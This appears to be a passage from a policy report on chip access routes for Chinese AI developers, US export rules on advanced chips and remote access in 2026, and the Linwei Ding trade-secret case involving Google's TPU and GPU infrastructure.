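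Two earlier allegations fit the patterns. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 Blackwell chips, which is close to DePue's later estimate for V4-Pro. In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. Kimi K3's pattern matches the GB200 or GB300, but not the B200 or B300. Neither allegation came with technical evidence, but both are more credible because they agree with a test that doesn't rely on them.

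### Smuggled chips

Criminal cases give the clearest descriptions of smuggled chips, but the numbers that prosecutors can document are small. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reviews several:

- In Florida, prosecutors told a court that a fake property company had shipped 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. The Justice Department says officers stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.
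- Three people allegedly used false buyers in Thailand to order servers with A100, A800 and H100 chips. A $170 million order for 750 servers failed because of the seller's compliance checks, and an order for another 500 also failed.
- Prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty.

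Together, the 400 A100s have about the same peak speed as 55 Blackwell chips, far too little for any of the runs in DePue's study. At $70,000 per chip, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro allegation would buy about 36,000 chips, roughly four times as many as the five runs needed together. This comparison is only illustrative, because Gerut doesn't identify the chips and the court has not established that the scheme took place.

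The Wire China describes another American case, Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. President Trump announced on the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

The documented cases mostly involve Ampere and Hopper chips, but they are a poor measure of how much Blackwell smuggling takes place. A lawyer whom Gerut interviewed says most investigations take years, so today's prosecutions largely concern older chips. Blackwell chips seem to have reached mainland China. According to The Vanguard, B300s were found exposed on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, though this doesn't show how they got there or whether anyone trains models on them.

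The best-known case is Megaspeed, which the US and Singaporean governments have both investigated. Fernholz places it at the centre of the offshore chip trade through its subsidiary Speedmatrix. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a company linked to Megaspeed's head was involved in smuggling banned Nvidia chips to a data centre in Shanghai. These remain allegations. In May, the investment firm Culper published a report on Megaspeed's dealings with Nvidia, but Culper was also betting that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it had a financial interest in making damaging claims.

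Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips being smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. That is about 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Fernholz attributes to Epoch a much higher estimate of about two million chips entering China by hidden routes in 2024 and 2025. The two estimates cover different routes and periods, but two million chips at the same price would cost $60 billion. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the two-million figure without knowing which chips it counts.

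Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support makes a large smuggled cluster harder to keep running, but stolen kernels still work on it because a smuggled H100 runs Hopper code exactly as a licensed one does.

### Rented chips abroad

Developers who rent chips abroad can use the newest ones without importing them. The largest example is a data-centre project in Malaysia, where the Wall Street Journal reported that workers were installing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Unemployment Labs cites the Journal's report as the source of its $70,000 price. If the chip count is right, ByteDance alone would have access to several times as many Blackwell chips as the study's five runs needed.

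Trade figures show plenty of capacity nearby. Epoch estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Fernholz. American and other cloud companies also have customers there, so only some of these chips can be serving Chinese developers. Kratsios's allegation about Thailand suggests that Malaysia is not the only location. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, also reports the US government's claim that Moonshot both bought systems and used foreign clouds.

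Rented chips could explain all six Blackwell patterns without any smuggling. As of 14 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, it did not appear to be illegal for Chinese companies to rent these chips abroad. Two days later, the Trump administration moved to restrict such rentals with a rule that the next section examines.

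Stolen Blackwell code runs as well on a rented chip as on an owned one, so renting is the route that most directly weakens the claim about hardware lock-in. Renting also leaves the thief more exposed, because the thief has to load stolen software onto machines that someone else controls, and the data-centre owner can cut off access. Governments therefore have a way to respond after a theft that they lack against chips already in China.

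### Stockpiled chips

DeepSeek's parent bought its A100s before the October 2022 export controls, and DeepSeek disclosed that it trained V3 on H800s. Moonshot also disclosed using H800s for Kimi K2 and K2.5. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until the US government tightened its rules in October 2023. These disclosures are good evidence of the types of chip used, but they cover only individual companies and can't be added up into a national total.

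DePue's results add some indirect evidence. If five major developers were still creating their newest readable models on Hopper chips in 2026, the supply of these chips must be substantial. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 leave the same pattern, so a Hopper match could mean a stockpiled H800, a smuggled or rented H100, or a licensed H200.

Old stockpiles matter less as chips fail and developers move to faster ones. For several years, though, a thief can use Hopper code on these chips, and no new export rule can prevent it.

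### Licensed H200s

Nvidia's accounts are the most reliable evidence on licensed sales. Interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts on 17 November that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and that its forecast included no further sales. She did not explain why, and Nvidia has not said whether the halt is permanent.

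The revenue figure covers all licensed Hopper products, so it doesn't show how many were H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, it would equal about 80,000 chips. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Washington had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, under licensing conditions that took effect in January.

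Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At the same price, they would cost about $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the sales figure. Perhaps buyers had paid for many of them in other quarters, or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sales to China. Knowing who owns the chips would help explain the difference.

If these H200s enter the mainland, they could matter more for stolen Hopper code than anything in the smuggling cases. Together, 600,000 H200s have nearly 90 times the peak 16-bit speed of 3,000 Blackwell chips, the top of DePue's best estimates. Beijing has been holding the H200s back to encourage use of domestic chips, so the value of stolen Hopper kernels now depends partly on whether China allows the imports. Nvidia's halt stops the supply from growing but doesn't affect the chips Chinese companies already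 have.

The evidence therefore points to different matching code for each access route.

| Access route | Chip generation | Quality of evidence | Chip-specific code that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Ampere (A100) and Hopper (H800) | Good for chip types, from developers' disclosures; poor for total numbers | Ampere and Hopper kernels; communication code for H800 clusters |
| Smuggling | Ampere and Hopper in court cases; Blackwell in allegations | Detailed for small shipments; large schemes unproven; national estimates uncertain | Ampere and Hopper kernels, and Blackwell kernels if the allegations are true |
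| Rental abroad | Blackwell in the cases reported here; other generations possible | Press reports and official allegations; starting weights fit but can't show location | Blackwell kernels and communication code for large Blackwell clusters |
| Licensed purchase | Hopper (H200) | Strong for revenue and the halt; press reports for chip numbers | Hopper kernels; settings that use the H200's larger memory |

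## The legal texts: what export rules cover and what they leave out

Two US rules from 2026 changed the legal position of these access routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued both under the Export Administration Regulations. The January rule opened a way to sell Hopper chips to China, and the November rule restricted rented computing. Both rules are about hardware and barely cover the code that runs on it.

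### Total processing performance

BIS compares chips by their total processing performance (TPP). An article in the National Law Review (2026) describes the calculation, which amounts to this:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the numbers)

Each step counts as two operations, so multiplying the first two factors gives the peak speed usually quoted for the chip. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. With 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same.

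TPP measures the n × p part of the effective-compute formula, the number of chips times their peak speed. It leaves out utilisation and algorithmic efficiency, the two factors that stolen code improves. Two developers at the same legal limit can therefore get very different amounts of training from their chips.

### The January rule on H200s

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It then switched to case-by-case review for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X is just under the first limit, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's Hopper chips qualify, but its Blackwell chips do not, since the B200 has a TPP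 of 36,000.

The exporter has to make nine certifications. The main conditions are:

- Exports must not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- China and Macau together may receive at most half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as American customers have received since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before it leaves.
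- The chips must not go to military, weapons or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen its customers so that such users cannot reach the chips remotely.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees.

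None of the nine certifications concerns the software the buyer runs. A Chinese company with licensed H200s could run stolen Hopper kernels on them without breaching these conditions, even if it broke other laws.

The cap on volume allows large exports of a chip that sells well in America. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong all came under such licences, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have already cleared American export controls, and Beijing now decides what happens to them.

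The rule eases licensing only for exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. A Chinese developer could therefore get a licence for H200s in Beijing more easily than for the same chips in its data centre in Malaysia.

### The November rule on remote access

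The second rule, in force since 19 November, deals with Chinese companies that use chips abroad. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop developers from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in third countries.

Its central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Being aware of a high probability that the chip will go to such a data centre counts as knowing. If a data centre's operator will not disclose enough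 about its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

The National Law Review article converts the threshold into a number of chips, which BIS did not do. For the H100, 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96, so 758 chips exceed the threshold. This agrees with TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

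| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

DePue inferred five Blackwell training runs from starting weights. The smallest, for MiniMax M3, used 500 to 600 chips by his best estimate, which is at least 18 million TPP and well over the limit. But 333 B200s stay under the limit, and at 35% utilisation they could perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of DeepSeek-V3's training in about 146 days. If stolen Blackwell code raised utilisation to 45%, the run would take about 113 days with no change in TPP.

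BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for sites to count as linked. A developer could rent 700 H100s at each of five unconnected sites, stay below the threshold at each, and use them for separate experiments. To train one large model across the sites, the developer would have to connect them, and BIS would then probably count them as one.

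The rule also covers indirect use. A Singaporean customer that trains a model for a Chinese company counts towards the limit, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The main exception is for data centres that provide this computing only for recommender systems, such as software that ranks products or videos. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate new content. The exception could matter to ByteDance, whose reported 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold. But chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS would depend on exporters' reports being true.

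Data centres that already provide significant computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That is a strong reason to comply for an operator that plans to buy Rubin chips next year, but a much weaker one for an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't explain what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no licence before the deadline. The rule also doesn't set out the factors BIS will weigh in its case-by-case reviews.

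### Licences for five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. These must include the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). BIS can add countries. It may also respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

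Another part of the rule makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. This could slow growth in the supply of Chinese-designed chips, which a thief would adapt stolen code to run on.

Finally, BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. Under one exception, described in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The new threshold is less than half that and applies to access rather than yearly shipments. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS kept the repealed rule's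 worldwide reach over foreign-made products that contain controlled chips.

The rule could still change because it is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. As of 1 December, Holland & Knight and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) described it as published and mentioned no amendment.

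### Whether BIS has authority over rented computing

Congress gave BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items within foreign countries. Renting out a chip does not move any item to the customer. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress has not passed the bill.

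BIS answers that it is still regulating chips and only looks at how people use them. If a data centre starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country, even though no chip moves. It also argues that part of this is not new. Since *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now reads those words to include a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing, and asks companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

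The two tests cover different arrangements. If a data centre has 1,000 H200s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese developer, the rented chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but they make up 60% of the data centre's computing power, so BIS's reading of the 2023 rule applies. If the data centre has 10,000 H200s and rents 1,000 to the developer, the share is 10%, but the rented chips total 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the new threshold.

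Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", which seems right. BIS has a stronger case when it attaches a condition to a new sale, because the chip crosses a border, than when it regulates chips that have been in the same racks for a year. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift for existing operators. But the 2018 law behind the regulations largely exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging agency decisions in court, so the dispute may stay unresolved for some time.

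BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Because much depends on case-by-case licensing, officials could apply the rule strictly or leniently without changing its text.

### What changes for each access route

For rented chips, the rule applies to new shipments immediately, although suppliers had 30 days to complete those already under way. Existing services can continue until February. Even if every operator then cuts off its large Chinese customers, models trained before the cutoff will keep appearing for months. A Blackwell pattern in the starting weights of a model released in spring 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of whether the rule works. The same pattern in a training run that began after the deadline would be more informative,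 though it could still come from a licensed data centre or from smuggled chips.

The largest gap is in the United States. The National Law Review article explains that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, so section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents it there. An ordinary customer using DeepSeek's public libraries would not face the risk that a thief would take by loading stolen American code onto machines within reach of the FBI.

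Smuggling was already illegal, so the new licences matter mainly because they add checks along the route. The documented shipments passed through Thailand and Malaysia, where a seller must now either get a licence or show that the recipient is American. Resale within those countries also needs a licence. The rules do not recover chips that smugglers have already delivered. Smugglers can also move to other transit countries or set up American companies as fronts, as the defendants in the Florida case did with their fake property business. Some rerouting could show up in trade figures within a few months.

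A Chinese company that sells old H800s from its stockpile to another Chinese company may formally need an American licence, but BIS has little means of enforcing this.

Licensed purchases are still allowed on the January terms. If Beijing let in the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, stolen Hopper code could run on hundreds of thousands more matching chips as fast as data centres could install them.

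### Whether training code is controlled

Section 744.24 covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and "associated software and technology". Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) shows that BIS used similar wording that year. This wording probably covers very little training code, because the regulations' list of controlled items ties software and technology mostly to the development or production of the listed hardware. That includes a chip's design files, but not a kernel that runs on the finished chip or a recipe for training a model.

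Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) includes two other software entries on the list, 5D002.z and 5D992.z, among the advanced-computing items. Both belong to the part of the list for encryption and information security, and training code does neither. Detailed know-how for installing and maintaining a controlled server is closer to being controlled, and a laboratory would need a ruling from BIS to be certain whether the rules cover a particular file.

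Export rules also restrict some code that is not on the control list. An American laboratory generally needs a licence to send unlisted private code to a company on the government's Entity List, such as Huawei. A separate provision restricts items for use in Chinese supercomputers and might apply to a large training cluster. These duties fall on whoever sends the code. They stop a laboratory from selling its kernels to Huawei, but they are unlikely to deter a hacker who has already decided to steal them.

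Section 734.7 excludes almost all published software from the regulations. Software counts as published if its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, though special rules apply to encryption. FlashAttention and DeepSeek's communication libraries qualify, so anyone may send them to China. A laboratory can take most of its own training code outside the regulations by publishing it.

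Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule does not cover permanent residents, recognised refugees or compiled code. When BIS introduced its chip controls in 2022, it also excluded deemed exports from the licence requirements. Since most training code is not on the control list, a laboratory can usually let a Chinese engineer read it without a licence. Export law therefore gives laboratories little protection against insiders, who can read the code as part of their jobs.

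According to Wiley Rein, BIS considers it an export to send source code abroad or offer it for download there. Letting a foreigner run software on an American server is not an export, as long as that person cannot download the software and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A laboratory can therefore let a foreign partner use its training system without handing over the kernels.

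The AI Diffusion Rule briefly added one product of training to the list, the unreleased weights of the most advanced models (entry 4E091). The entry did not cover the code that produced those weights. BIS never enforced it and has now repealed it. The condition on weights in the January rule remains, so a Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s faces a specific limit on passing on its customers' weights that an American laboratory does not.

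### Trade-secret and economic-espionage law

The main legal protection for private training code is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Under it, stealing a trade secret for commercial gain carries up to 10 years in prison, and stealing one to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15. Prosecutors used this law in the Google case. A 2016 law also lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue. Neither law depends on which chips the code needs, so a Blackwell kernel and a portable training recipe can have the same protection.

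To claim a trade secret, the owner has to show that the information has economic value because others don't know it, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a laboratory guards its kernels loosely because it expects chip controls to make them useless to a thief, a defendant can argue that the laboratory failed the second condition and the kernels were never a trade secret.

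These laws work best against people whom American police can arrest. They can deter an engineer in California, but a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service and never travels has little to fear. They also take effect after the theft, when the copy may already be abroad. Adding training code to the export control list would give prosecutors another charge but would not make the code harder to copy, and it would require licences for ordinary work with foreign colleagues.

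### Do export controls weaken dependence on Nvidia?

Nvidia has argued for years that American chips should be on sale in China so that developers there keep building on CUDA. Jensen Huang often made this case as chief executive. The Vanguard USA reports that he resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over Megaspeed. Some officials agree with Nvidia, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said in July 2025 that Washington should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. They argue that without those sales, Chinese customers will buy Huawei's chips and Chinese engineers will write the missing software.

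Supporters of controls reply that China wants independence from Nvidia whatever the United States sells. Lohn's testimony described how China promoted domestic suppliers even when this meant shortages, and the Chinese government has since held up licensed H200s in Hong Kong. If China limits its own purchases, American sales cannot keep it very dependent on Nvidia, and each chip that gets through adds to its computing power in the meantime.

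The evidence partly supports both sides. Huawei and Meituan learned to train large models on domestic chips while the controls were in force, which is consistent with Nvidia's argument. But the Chinese government was also promoting domestic chips, so nobody can tell how much of the progress the controls caused. The H200 licences could have been a useful test of whether Chinese companies return to Nvidia when they can, but Beijing's restrictions and Nvidia's halt to shipments in November have spoiled it.

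Dependence on Nvidia and access to its chips have opposite effects on the value of stolen code. In the invented example from the section on economic theory, the fleet's owner has 20,000 Hopper chips, and stolen Hopper code raises their utilisation from 35% to 45%, which adds 2,000 PFLOP/s. If sales resume and the owner buys 30,000 H200s, the same code adds 5,000 PFLOP/s from the first day. Chinese engineers would still depend on CUDA, but this wouldn't protect the code, because they would have plenty of chips to run it on.

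Now suppose that sales stop and the owner doubles its Ascend fleet to 100,000 chips. The stolen code still adds 2,000 PFLOP/s on the old Hopper chips. Suppose engineers also port it to Ascend and recover half of the relative gain. If porting takes 12 of the 18 months in which the code stays valuable, the port adds an average of about 950 PFLOP/s over those 18 months. If practice cuts the delay to three months, the port adds about 2,400 PFLOP/s, and the total gain rises from about 2,950 to 4,400 PFLOP/s, close to the gain with unrestricted H200 sales. On these assumptions, stopping sales reduces what a thief gains, but much of the reduction disappears once Chinese engineers become quick at porting.

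If Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out regardless of American policy, that policy has little effect on either figure. In that case, as the Hopper chips age and go out of use, there are gradually fewer machines of the kind stolen CUDA code was written for, and the code's remaining value depends increasingly on how well it can be ported to other chips.

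## The trial record of code and designs stolen from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centres while he was preparing to go into business in China. His trial in San Francisco produced an unusually full public account of what he stole and what he hoped to do with it. Much of the material concerned Google's own chips, which no Chinese company could buy, so it was a strange choice if stolen technology is worth little without matching chips.

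### The charges and the present state of the case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres, including software that helped GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, work efficiently. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) charged him with stealing four trade secrets. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) expanded these to seven categories and charged each as both theft and economic espionage, for a total of fourteen counts. The case came from a joint team of the Justice and Commerce Departments. The team had until then focused on export controls, according to GZERO Media's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*.

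Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026. For the seven espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in August that they had not, and acquitted him on those counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, months after the charged thefts.

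The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts the fine at $25,000.

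Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). At trial, his lawyers disputed his intentions and the legal status of the documents rather than the copying, so the appeals are unlikely to change the list of what he took.

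### Seven categories, sorted by hardware

The indictment describes each category in a sentence or two, so the table's last column is partly a judgement. A SmartNIC is a network card that takes over communication work from a server's main processor.

| Material | Hardware it concerns | Use to someone without that hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction sets and internal specifications for the main parts of the TPU | Google's TPU | Designing a similar chip |
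| Design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems | Google's TPU | Designing chips, servers and clusters |
| Designs for software that manages TPUs, carries data between them and shares out work | Google's TPU | Ideas for communication and scheduling |
| Design and performance of GPU machines and systems | GPUs in Google's own servers | Building other large clusters |
| Designs for software that carries data between GPUs and shares out work | GPUs in Google's own servers | Scheduling methods, and communication methods after changes |
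| Specifications for a data-transfer component on the SmartNIC | Google's network card | Designing a similar network chip |
| Designs for the SmartNIC's networking software | Google's network card | Networking methods for other large clusters |

The claim about hardware lock-in applies most closely to the two GPU categories. The indictment states only that Google bought its GPUs from another technology company, probably Nvidia. A Chinese company with Nvidia chips could have used this material most directly. But Google had built its own servers and network cards around the chips, so the communication methods would probably have needed changes even in another Nvidia cluster.

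None of the seven categories covers kernels, model definitions or training recipes. Ding's job also gave him access to information about Google's AI models, but the charges concern only the infrastructure used to train and run them.

The charges also describe specifications and design documents rather than source code, although some press reports, such as InternetUA's *США запровадили санкції проти п'яти китайських компаній через викрадення ШІ-технологій Google* (2026), mention stolen code. A thief who has only a design document must still write the software, whatever chips he owns.

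Suppose the stolen material stays valuable for 18 months and the thief gets its full benefit once the software is running. If source code takes one month to set up on matching chips and seven months to port to others, it delivers 94% of its possible value on matching chips and 61% on others. If writing the same software from a design takes 12 months for matching chips and 13 for others, the figures are 33% and 28%. On these invented numbers, the design documents are worth much less than the code, but their value drops only slightly if the thief has the wrong chips.

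The most portable item was probably the cluster management system, which prioritizes jobs and assigns them to thousands of chips. The 2024 indictment listed its design specifications as a separate trade secret and described the system as managing work on both TPUs and GPUs. Software that already works with two such different chips might need only modest changes to work with a third.

A better management system also helps the whole fleet. In the invented example from the section on economic theory, the rival without Blackwell chips has 17,000 PFLOP/s. Suppose this figure already accounts for its chips being idle 15% of the time because of faults and delays between jobs. If better software cut the idle time to 10%, each chip would do about 6% more work, adding 1,000 PFLOP/s, while stolen Blackwell kernels would add nothing. InternetUA, citing the South China Morning Post, says that managing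 thousands of processors efficiently is one of the main problems Chinese developers face under the chip controls. At Meituan, automatic recovery and better handling of communication failures cut the cluster's daily fault rate by more than 70%.

### Using a stolen design to build hardware

Google developed the TPU for its own data centres and rents it to customers through Google Cloud. A thief without TPUs could not run software written for them. Renting TPUs would hardly have made the stolen software designs more useful, because Google already supplies software for the chips it rents out.

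A chip's design can still help someone build another chip. The first category covers the TPU's four main components: the TensorCore, which does most of the arithmetic; a second core for sparse computation (work on data that is mostly zeros); the interface to memory; and the links between chips. Chip designers have to decide how large to make each component, how the components exchange data and which instructions control them, and Google's specifications would show them one set of choices that works.

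Prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that Google had spent more than ten years developing its AI supercomputer. According to the prosecution's expert witnesses, she said, the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). Nobody has published a test of how much time the documents would save.

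In the effective-compute formula, a stolen chip design raises the peak speed of the rival's future chips or lets the rival have them sooner. The 50,000 Ascend chips in the earlier example contribute 10,000 PFLOP/s. If a new batch of 50,000 domestic chips would otherwise have performed the same, a stolen design that made them 10% faster would add 1,000 PFLOP/s. That is half of what the stolen Hopper code added, and it might take years to arrive, but it requires no Nvidia chips.

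The TPU material therefore counts against the simple form of the claim, which assumes that a thief can only run what he steals. Controls on Nvidia chips do not reduce the value of a stolen chip design, and they may increase it by giving Chinese companies more reason to make their own chips. The controls on manufacturing matter more here, because a rival with complete TPU specifications still needs a factory that can produce the chip.

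Designs also lose value as other companies solve the same problems. Huawei and Meituan have since reported training very large models on Chinese chips, and neither company appears in the charges against Ding. Documents that could have saved a Chinese designer years of work in 2023 would probably save less time now.

### Plans to replicate and adapt the platform

Ding became involved with two Chinese start-ups whose plans were close to his work at Google. Rongshu, based in Beijing, offered him the post of chief technology officer in June 2022 and planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. In 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build a cluster management system for training large models.

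In November 2023, Ding sent members of a Zhisuan chat group a document that referred to their experience with Google's "ten-thousand-card" platform (a card is one AI chip on its circuit board). The document added that they "just need to replicate and upgrade it" and then develop a platform suited to "China's national conditions". Ding evidently expected to adapt what he copied, so he did not see the difference in hardware as a reason to give up.

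The phrase about national conditions is vague. It could refer to domestic chips, to clusters that mix whatever chips a customer could get, or simply to Chinese customers and regulations. The US government had tightened its chip export rules a month earlier, so a shortage of Nvidia chips would have been an obvious thing to plan for, but the quoted passage does not mention one.

The evidence of an interest in hardware is more direct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* describes trial evidence that Ding intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by assisting with an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom machine-learning chips. This fits the idea that the TPU documents were useful for building chips. However, Chhabria found no indication that Ding meant to give the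 trade secrets to anyone in the government, so Ding may have planned to sell his expertise and keep the documents to himself.

Zhisuan could hardly have used a platform of this size on its own. Ten thousand chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $300 million, far more than most start-ups can afford. An internal memo from December 2023 shows that the company intended to serve government agencies and universities. The value of the stolen designs would then have depended on how many chips these customers had, so the thief's own chip count would have been a poor measure of the danger.

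Prosecutors most closely documented Ding's use of the stolen material to seek investment, which required no chips. Priedeman told the jury that Ding copied more documents when potential investors asked for technical details. Zhisuan won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, and according to the indictment Ding agreed to give an affiliated company a 7% stake in exchange for capital. The US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities in October 2026. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

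Ding began copying files in May 2022, about five months before the first of the current American controls on AI chips. Any chip scarcity the controls caused is therefore unlikely to have been his original motive, though the controls may later have made his offer more attractive to investors.

### What the case leaves uncertain

The trial evidence that prosecutors and reporters have described does not show that Google's designs improved anyone's training. Defence lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The Straits Times reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, and the State Department accuses the company of engaging in or benefiting from significant theft. Neither gives a measured speed gain or names a model trained with the platform.

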